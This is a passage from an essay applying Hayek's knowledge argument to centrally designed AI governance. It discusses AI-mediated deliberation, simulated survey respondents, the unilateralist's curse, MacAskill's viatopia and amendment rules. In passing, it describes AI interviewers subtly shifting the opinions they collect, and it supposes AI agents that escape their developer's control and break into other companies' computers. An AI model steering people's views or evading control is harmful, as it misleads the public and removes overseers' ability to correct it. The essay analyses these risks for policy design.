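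Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, though the mediators were other participants, not professionals. Group members' views also moved closer together afterwards, which didn't happen when people only exchanged opinions. An online citizens' assembly of about 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population, produced similar results.

This goes beyond a survey because people reacted to one another's views and some changed their own, so it might help with values that people have yet to form. The revised statements took up the minority's criticisms, although support for the majority's position grew. But we can't tell from the convergence alone whether people learned from each other or just gave way to a well-written paragraph. A statement that everybody can accept may also be too vague to act on. Patients could all agree that medical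 AI should be "honest and compassionate" without deciding what it should tell the man whose daughter is about to marry.

The system also worked only with what people wrote, and it didn't check facts. It could have taken a pharmacist's empty shelves into account only if she had thought to mention them, because nobody was there to ask her.

### Simulated respondents

A centre that could simulate people accurately would hardly need to ask them anything. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate people in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer other questions as that person would.

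The simulated people are usually described as 85% accurate on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, but they matched only about 69% of a person's answers. The 85% figure comes from dividing 69% by 81%, which is roughly how many of their own earlier answers the real participants matched when they retook the survey two weeks later. This adjustment is fair because a simulation can't be expected to predict answers that people change at random.

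A simulation given only basic facts such as a person's age, sex, race and politics scored 71% on the same scale. So the two-hour interview helped, but much of the accuracy was possible without it. In economic games, where people decide how to divide money, the interviews gave no clear advantage.

Later tests were less encouraging. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), a group including Tianyi Peng and Olivier Toubia built a simulated "twin" of each member of a large American panel, using the person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. They then compared the twins' answers with those of the real people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answer and the twin's was about 0.2, so the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

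The two results conflict less than they appear to. If 69 people in 100 answer yes to a question, a simulation that always predicts yes is right 69% of the time without any information about individuals. A correlation measures how well the simulation distinguishes people from one another, which is much harder. The digital twins were also tested on new experiments, some of them unlike anything in the data used to build them.

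The pattern of errors matters more for a settlement than the average error. The twins' answers varied less than real people's did, and they were more accurate for people who were educated, well off or politically moderate. A committee that relied on them would know less about people who are less educated, poorer or further from the political centre, who are already the least likely to be on it. These tests used language models from 2024 and 2025, and better models may narrow the gap.

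Some gaps would remain however good the model was. A simulation of a patient won't account for the clinic having no morphine unless somebody has put this fact in the data. And if the real patient hasn't yet decided what she wants, the simulation has no answer to match.

### When asking changes the answer

An AI that gathers opinions from millions of people can also influence them. In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters did. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

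Those systems were trying to persuade people, but an AI interviewer that is supposed to listen could also influence them without openly arguing. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favored one side, and both their texts and the opinions they gave afterwards shifted toward that side.

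Human interviewers influence people too, but if a thousand of them each lean a little in their own direction, many of the errors cancel out. A single AI system that leans a little will lean the same way in every interview. If 49% of people favour a rule, and the AI's phrasing moves three people in every hundred from opposing it to supporting it, the centre will find a 52% majority that it created itself. Interviewing more people only makes the false result look more certain.

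One interview in the larger Anthropic study hints at the problem. A student in Japan told the interviewer that Claude seemed to be the one deciding where to draw the line in how they used it, and added that even this remark didn't feel like their own opinion.

AI may also make people's answers more alike before anyone collects them. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people from India and the United States write about their own cultures, some with AI suggestions. The suggestions made the two groups' writing more similar, mostly because Indian participants came to write more like American ones. If people used such a tool to answer a consultation on the medical rule, the centre might mistake a shared writing style for a shared view.

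Different models give surprisingly similar answers. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and most of the rest compared it to a weaver. The Meta study found that models also expressed a narrow range of values. This affects consultations too, because AI often writes the answers that people choose between. In OpenAI's project, models wrote all four answers to each request. The company asked for a range of viewpoints, which helps, but participants could rank only the answers the models had written.

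These distortions could reinforce each other, as in Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues' model, where an AI learns from beliefs it has already shaped. The experiments so far are too short to show how much this happens in practice.

### What a fair test would look like

Most of these studies judged AI by whether it matched people's answers or whether people liked the result. A test for a settlement should check whether AI finds information that matters for the terms and that the designers would otherwise miss.

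The medical rule could provide a test. Suppose 60 health districts adopt the rule, and a central AI system interviews patients and reads the records in all of them. Each district also has a board of nurses, pharmacists and patients that works separately from the AI. Every six months, the AI and the boards each list the harms they think the rule is causing, before seeing the other's list. Independent investigators then visit homes and clinics to check the lists. They also visit some households at random, including ones where nobody uses AI, to look for harms on neither list.

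The overlap between the lists would give a rough idea of how many harms both had missed. Suppose the investigators confirm 30 harms on the AI's list and 25 on the boards', with 15 on both. The boards found half of the AI's 30, so if the two methods work independently, the boards' 25 are probably about half of all the harms, which would make the total about 50. The lists contain 40 between them, so about 10 would be missing from both. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate would be too low if both methods tend to find the same obvious harms, which is likely. The random visits would help to correct this.

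A test of values would need patients to make real choices. The AI would predict which version of the rule each patient wants, and the patient would then choose one and be free to change it later. High overall accuracy wouldn't be enough, because if 80% of patients choose a frank answer, an AI that predicts frankness for everyone is right 80% of the time but wrong about every patient who wanted something else. The researchers should report how often the AI is right about those other patients, and whether it beats a short questionnaire that asks people directly.

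The researchers could measure the AI's influence by randomly assigning patients to an AI interview, a human interview or no interview before they choose. If patients interviewed by the AI choose frankness more often than those who had no interview, the interview has changed the preferences it was meant to measure. That might be harmless, since a conversation can help people think. Using several AI interviewers with different styles would help show whether people were thinking for themselves, because if they weren't, their choices would differ depending on the interviewer's style.

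The test should also track whether the twelve act on each confirmed harm, and they should say in advance which findings would make them change the rule. Otherwise, a system could discover in its first month that the district lacks morphine, and the district could still lack it a year later. Somebody other than the AI's developer should run the test.

The trial would have to last for years, because the first nurses to take part would have learned their skills before the AI arrived. At least some districts should continue the trial until a good share of the nurses have trained with the AI already in place, and the researchers should then compare what those nurses notice with what their older colleagues notice.

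## How much central design the argument rules out

Almost every law and treaty is drafted by a few people who know very little about most of those who will have to obey it. If the knowledge argument ruled out all such texts, it would be too broad. Few people would reject a law against theft because its drafters could not list what every household owns.

The definition of central design answers part of this objection, since it covers only settlements that people cannot change. Voters in a democracy can replace legislators, and governments can renegotiate or leave treaties. But the drafters' ignorance can still do harm until somebody changes the text, so the sort of rules they write also matters.

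### Hayek's model constitution

Hayek did not object to designing rules as such. He drafted a model constitution in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (Hayek, 1982). He feared that interest groups would capture democratic governments, and Jerram (2026) points out that Hayek kept revising his remedy from 1960 until the end of the 1970s.

Under the constitution's basic clause, the government could coerce people in normal times only by enforcing general rules of conduct. Such a rule has to apply to an unknown number of future cases. It should help to maintain an overall order in which people pursue their own ends, without aiming at a particular result, and it must not be intended or known to affect mainly certain identifiable people or groups. A law against fraud would meet these conditions, since lawmakers need not know who will cheat whom, but an order requiring one cannery to use glass jars would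 not.

Hayek proposed that a Legislative Assembly make these rules. People would vote for it only once, in the year they turned 45, choosing members of their own age to serve for 15 years. Members could not stand again and would have guaranteed public posts afterwards, so they would have little reason to please a party. A second assembly, elected much as parliaments are now, would run public services within the first assembly's rules. A constitutional court would settle disputes between the two, sometimes by finding that neither had the power it claimed.

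Hayek's draft constitution is very detailed about officials, even suggesting that legislators' pay be linked to the average for the twenty best-paid government posts, but it leaves almost everything about how citizens live open. Hayek also thought that regulations on health, safety and production methods could take the form of general rules, so someone who accepts his argument about knowledge can still support safety rules for AI.

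The historian Ronald Hamowy, in *The Hayekian Model of Government in an Open Society*, objected that no court could apply Hayek's tests. Every statute has a concrete purpose, even one against theft, and any new ban mainly affects an identifiable group, the people who do what it forbids. Judges who read the tests strictly would have to strike down nearly every new prohibition, while a loose reading would stop very little. Hamowy thought that only firm limits on the subjects of legislation, based on a theory of rights, could restrain a government.

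He was probably right that a rule's form is weak protection against oppression, since a harsh rule can apply to everyone equally. The tests are more useful for judging how much the drafters must know. A law against fraud requires hardly any knowledge of particular people, while an order about jars requires a lot. The difference is one of degree, but it can guide drafters even if a court could not draw a sharp line.

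### Four clauses

Framework rules leave people free to decide the particulars for themselves, while detailed terms fix the particulars for them. A useful test is what the drafters would need to know about particular people for the clause to work well. A clause's length says little about which kind it is. A forty-page list of banned chemicals can leave people free to do nearly everything else, while "AI must make people's lives better" is six words long but lets whoever interprets it decide what a better life is.

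Suppose the twelve designers of the medical rule next draft a worldwide settlement, and its first clause bans anyone from using AI to make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. They need technical advice about which kinds of AI help are dangerous, but they need to know very little about individual people's circumstances, because almost nobody has a good reason to want an exception. But a laboratory working on a vaccine during an outbreak might have one, and its staff would know this before the designers did. The ban is a good framework rule if the laboratory can get an exemption quickly.

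The second clause caps compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The cap is general in form, since the same number applies to everybody, but the twelve would know that it mainly affects a handful of companies. The number would also go out of date. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, then after five years a developer could stay under the cap and train a model that would have needed 32 times the cap at the start. The twelve could instead state the cap's purpose and let another body adjust the number. Hayek would have worried about that, because he thought officials gained most of their uncontrolled power when legislatures handed them technical questions.

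The third clause gives everyone an equal share of a fund that AI companies pay into. With $2 trillion a year in the fund and 8 billion people, each person would get $250 a year. Since people receive money rather than goods, the twelve don't need to know whether a family would rather mend its roof or pay school fees. But $250 buys much more in some countries than in others, and in a household that shares one phone, the eldest son might collect everybody's share. The size of the fund is a different kind of problem, because a bigger fund benefits most recipients at the expense of the companies' owners, and the twelve could not resolve that conflict just by learning more.

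The last clause requires AI to promote human flourishing by a standard that the twelve write. That standard would affect every conversation in which someone asks for advice. To write it well, the twelve would need to know what people value, including values that people have not formed yet. Even if worded vaguely, this clause would have the most detailed effects of the four, and the knowledge argument counts most heavily against it. The twelve could turn it into a framework rule by letting users define flourishing for themselves.

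### What expertise can settle

In *Interests and Theories in Constitutional Choice*, Vanberg and Buchanan (1989) divided a person's preferences about rules, which economists often treat as one thing, into the person's theory of how a rule will work and the person's interest in the results. They connected theories with the idea of political agreement as a dialogue, and interests with the idea of agreement as a social contract. If two people disagree only about how a compute cap will work, evidence might lead them to agree. If one of them owns an AI company and the other wants a larger payment from the fund, they may understand each other perfectly and still have to bargain.

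Each of the four clauses raises questions of both kinds.

| Clause | A question about how it will work | A question about interests |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen ban | Which kinds of AI help make an attack more likely? | How much delay to medical research will patients accept? |
| Compute cap | How closely does training compute track danger? | Who would lose by waiting for better AI? |
| Income formula | How will the payments affect prices and work? | Who should pay, and how much? |
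| Flourishing standard | Does a given style of answer leave users lonelier? | What does each person want from life? |

A small group of experts may be good enough for the questions in the middle column. But interests are dispersed, because each person has their own. So a central group has a better claim to explain what a cap would do than to decide whose losses are acceptable.

The split isn't perfect, because people outside the group also know something about how rules work. A nurse, for example, can see what a rule does on her ward. Experts also have interests of their own: the engineers who know most about a compute cap may work for the companies it would hold back, and the leaders who signed the White House accord were in a similar position. If the twelve relied on such people for facts, they would need a way to check whether the advice mainly reflected how the rule works or what suits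 the adviser.

### Ten chances to make the same mistake

There is a serious case for deciding some matters centrally. The twelve could not hold a public consultation on which steps in making a pathogen are hardest, because the consultation would spread dangerous knowledge. A six-month consultation would also be too slow if AI agents had escaped their developer's control and were breaking into other companies' computers.

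Leaving a decision to many separate actors can also go wrong even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. In one of their examples, perhaps only four governments knew the hydrogen bomb's mechanism until the late 1970s, and each had kept it secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive*, who thought that nuclear secrecy did more harm than good, worked it out and published it.

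Suppose ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If *p* is the chance that one actor makes the mistake and *N* is the number of actors, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

So there is a 65% chance of a release, even though each developer is right nine times out of ten. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The outcome depends on the most optimistic developer, so adding more developers makes a mistaken release more likely.

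This is a strong reason not to let every developer decide alone, but a weaker one for giving the decision to a small group. If a single developer decided for all ten, the risk would fall from 65% to 10%. If all ten voted and a release needed six votes, it would fall to about 1 in 7,000. The vote does best because it uses ten separate judgments. But if the ten relied on the same faulty safety test, they would all make the same mistake, and the risk would be 10% whether they voted or acted alone.

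Actors can also protect themselves by being more cautious, without any central decision. In one version of their model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large a benefit an actor should expect before going ahead. With two actors, the estimated benefit should be at least about half the size of a typical error, and with four, about the full size. But everyone has to recognise the situation and follow the same policy, and a developer who thinks the others are too timid would break it.

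The curse therefore supports a binding joint decision about dangerous releases, but not central control of matters where one actor's mistake leaves the others free to carry on. A worldwide settlement could restrict a few dangers that spread and leave other questions to national governments, districts and patients.

A defender of wider central control could answer that narrow limits need broad enforcement. To catch everybody who asks for help with a pathogen, somebody may have to monitor conversations that have nothing to do with pathogens. That is a drawback, though the settlement could forbid the monitors to use what they learn for other purposes. The limits might also grow, because whoever decides what is dangerous can add to them.

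Hayek faced a similar problem with emergencies, which he thought governments had always used as a pretext for eroding freedom. In his constitution, the Legislative Assembly could declare an emergency, but would have to hand the extra powers to the government instead of using them itself. The Assembly could take the powers back at any time and later compensate people who had suffered under them. For AI, the equivalent would be to let one body declare that a system is out of control and another order the shutdown.

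Hamowy thought that Hayek had forgotten his own argument. If officials know too little to direct society in ordinary times, he asked, why would they do any better in a crisis, when everything is more complicated? He cited the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War as an example of what emergency powers can lead to. This is a good objection to broad emergency powers, but it has less force against an order to switch off one dangerous system, which requires much less knowledge than running an economy. The officials giving that order still might not know which hospitals depend on the system, so hospitals would need a way to tell them within hours.

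### Where recent writers draw the line

Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to remain safe while also helping people to flourish. They note that avoiding harm is easier to measure than promoting a good life, and easier to justify to people with different values. For flourishing, they want users and communities to choose the goals, with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of "one institutional or moral chokepoint". This position allows common safety limits, but does not by itself establish that one central body should set them.

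It also depends on telling safety and flourishing apart. Laukkonen and colleagues reasonably count manipulation and threats to users' autonomy among the concerns of safety work, but a central body could stretch the category. It might decide, for instance, that a blunt prognosis is unsafe because it can cause despair, and so stop patients from choosing whether to hear one. A better test is whether the harm reaches people who have no say in it, and whether the drafters would need local knowledge to prevent it. A pandemic reaches everyone, and preventing one mostly takes technical knowledge. Despair over a prognosis mainly affects the patient and the family, who know far more about it than any drafter.

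In Forethought's essay, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity should aim for "viatopia", a society that is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares this to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to see where they are. A viatopia might have material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe and good ways of making decisions together. He doubts that people can get through the arrival of superintelligence by solving one urgent problem at a time, because many huge problems will come at once and people will need a way to rank them.

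Most of that could be framework rules. But MacAskill also wants viatopian arrangements to be hard to overturn, so somebody would have to choose which arrangements to protect. If a small group chose them, the knowledge argument would apply to that choice.

Goldstein and Salib call the proposal "faint-heartedly liberal", meaning that it sounds liberal in the abstract but could be illiberal in practice. MacAskill's formal definition requires a viatopia to be worth, in expectation, at least half as much as a guaranteed best feasible future. Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group with good morals that could end democracy and steer society indefinitely. The takeover has a 20% chance of succeeding, which would produce a society worth 50% of the maximum. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce one worth 45%. If failure is worth nothing, the takeover is worth only 10% on average,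 but it offers the only chance of reaching a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which option MacAskill's view recommends.

He can easily reply that defining viatopia does not commit him to maximising the chance of reaching one, so he could prefer 45% to 10%. The knowledge argument also gives a reason to doubt the example's assumption that the group would do so well if it succeeded. Its members could have good morals and still not know how their rules were affecting a district without morphine.

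Their second target is the long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a flourishing society would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that it could be worth spending many centuries on this. Goldstein and Salib reply that even 3% annual growth would make the economy about 360 times larger in 200 years. To finish reflecting before such a change, people would have to prevent the growth. That would require extensive central control and would stop people from trying things and learning from them.

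MacAskill now thinks the reflection might be quite short, because superintelligence could do so much thinking so quickly. That would avoid two centuries without growth, but Goldstein and Salib ask what should happen if the AI reaches conclusions that people reject. It could argue for them in public like anyone else, or somebody could impose them. Only public argument would give people time to work out what they value, and it might take decades however fast the AI thinks.

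Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, uses Hayek's argument against something much more ordinary, statutes written specifically for AI. To regulate self-driving cars well, he argues, legislators would need to understand sensors and software. They would also need to know how people in each community treat traffic rules, how much risk each person will accept, and what the local roads and weather are like. He prefers general law about contracts, fraud and compensation for harm, which judges can apply to new facts. For example, a shopping website may show a countdown to the end of a sale that never ends, but fraud law already forbids deceiving customers for gain, whatever technology the seller uses.

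The countdown is a good example of a framework rule working in a situation its authors could not have imagined. But general law of this kind relies largely on lawsuits, which miss harms that no victim notices, and no defendant could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Dickinson doesn't rule out new law, but thinks legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". A ban on making pathogens could meet that description.

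His argument is mainly about elected legislatures, which are far more inclusive than a committee of twelve. If he is right that even legislatures can't write good detailed terms for AI, a more inclusive process would help only to a limited extent. It would be more important to write fewer detailed terms and leave more decisions to people who know the particular cases.

### What permanence adds

Drafters of a lasting settlement need to know about the future as well as the present. Suppose, using invented figures, that a settlement has 30 clauses and each has an independent 5% chance per decade of becoming badly out of date. The chance that none is badly out of date is about 21% after one decade and 1% after three. So even drafters who get everything right at the start should expect to need amendments.

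Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, recount that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Countries took about three decades to agree on an amendment to deal with them. Cihon, Maas and Kemp present this as a drawback of having separate treaties for ozone and climate. It is also an example of a narrow central rule with a harmful side effect, which would have been worse if nobody had been able to amend the treaty.

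When international AI governance had barely begun, Cihon and colleagues asked whether one global institution should oversee it. They found that a single institution can coordinate policy better than several separate ones, and that poorer countries struggle to send people to many separate meetings. Spreading decisions across many institutions may therefore exclude some of the people whose knowledge a central designer would lack. A single institution also need not be centrally designed in the sense used here, because its members might be able to change its rules.

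Big institutions are slow to create. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. A central institution can also be hard to reform, and easier to lobby because lobbyists have only one place to go. Cihon and colleagues concluded that locking in a bad structure could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They suggested periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, under which a rule expires unless its makers renew it.

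### Review dates, local variation and appeals

Review dates would help with facts that go out of date and with side effects that take time to appear. How well they work depends largely on what happens if the reviewers can't agree. If the pathogen ban expired whenever negotiations failed, one government could end it by refusing to agree, so the ban should stay in force until the reviewers agree to change it. The flourishing standard should expire unless they renew it, because an outdated standard would keep interfering in people's lives.

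The voting rule for amendments also matters, because the unilateralist's curse applies in reverse when a single mistaken party can block a good change. Suppose ten governments consider a good amendment, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If the amendment needs all ten votes, it has a 65% chance of failing. If it needs seven, the chance of failure is just over 1%. A settlement that requires unanimity for amendments may therefore be close to permanent in practice, even if everyone wants to improve it.

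However, review can't undo every effect of a decision. Correcting a rule five years later doesn't help a patient who died in pain, and nobody can recall a powerful model once people all over the world have copied it. For decisions like these, the twelve would have to find out more in advance or leave the option open.

Local variation deals more directly with local harms. A district without morphine could adopt a gentler version of the medical rule, and other districts could learn from the results. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom to AI. Ostrom studied communities that managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems themselves, in some cases for centuries. Their rules tended to suit local conditions, most of the people affected could help change those rules, and the communities had cheap local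 ways of settling disputes. Larger systems were made up of small groups inside bigger ones.

This is encouraging evidence that people can govern themselves without a central designer, but fishermen in one village can watch each other's boats, and it is much harder to see what someone on another continent is doing with a copied AI model. Local variation in rules also would not protect against a pandemic, which can start in whichever district has the weakest rule. And some districts would treat their minorities badly, just as the men who ran the forestry groups ignored what women knew.

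Goldstein and Salib imagine a far-future civilisation with many levels of government, in which the rules demand less as they cover more people. Something similar could work much sooner. The whole world might share only a few prohibitions, and countries and then districts could add more specific rules. Individuals could make the most detailed decisions, as when a patient chooses whether to hear a prognosis before a wedding.

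Rights of appeal would help when an affected person knows a fact that the decision-makers do not know or have ignored. The casual worker with a false debt could have had it cancelled by showing which fortnights she had worked, if she still had her payslips and the tribunal had the power to cancel the debt. If officials also had to apply the result to similar cases, her knowledge would help people who never appealed.

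But people can appeal only against harms they know about. For hidden harms such as the biased risk score, a settlement would need to let auditors or researchers examine the records and bring a case on behalf of everyone affected. Whoever hears the case must also be independent of the designers. If the twelve appointed the judges, chose what the auditors could see and decided when to hold a review, they could avoid learning about harms they didn't want to know about, even with all of these remedies formally in place.
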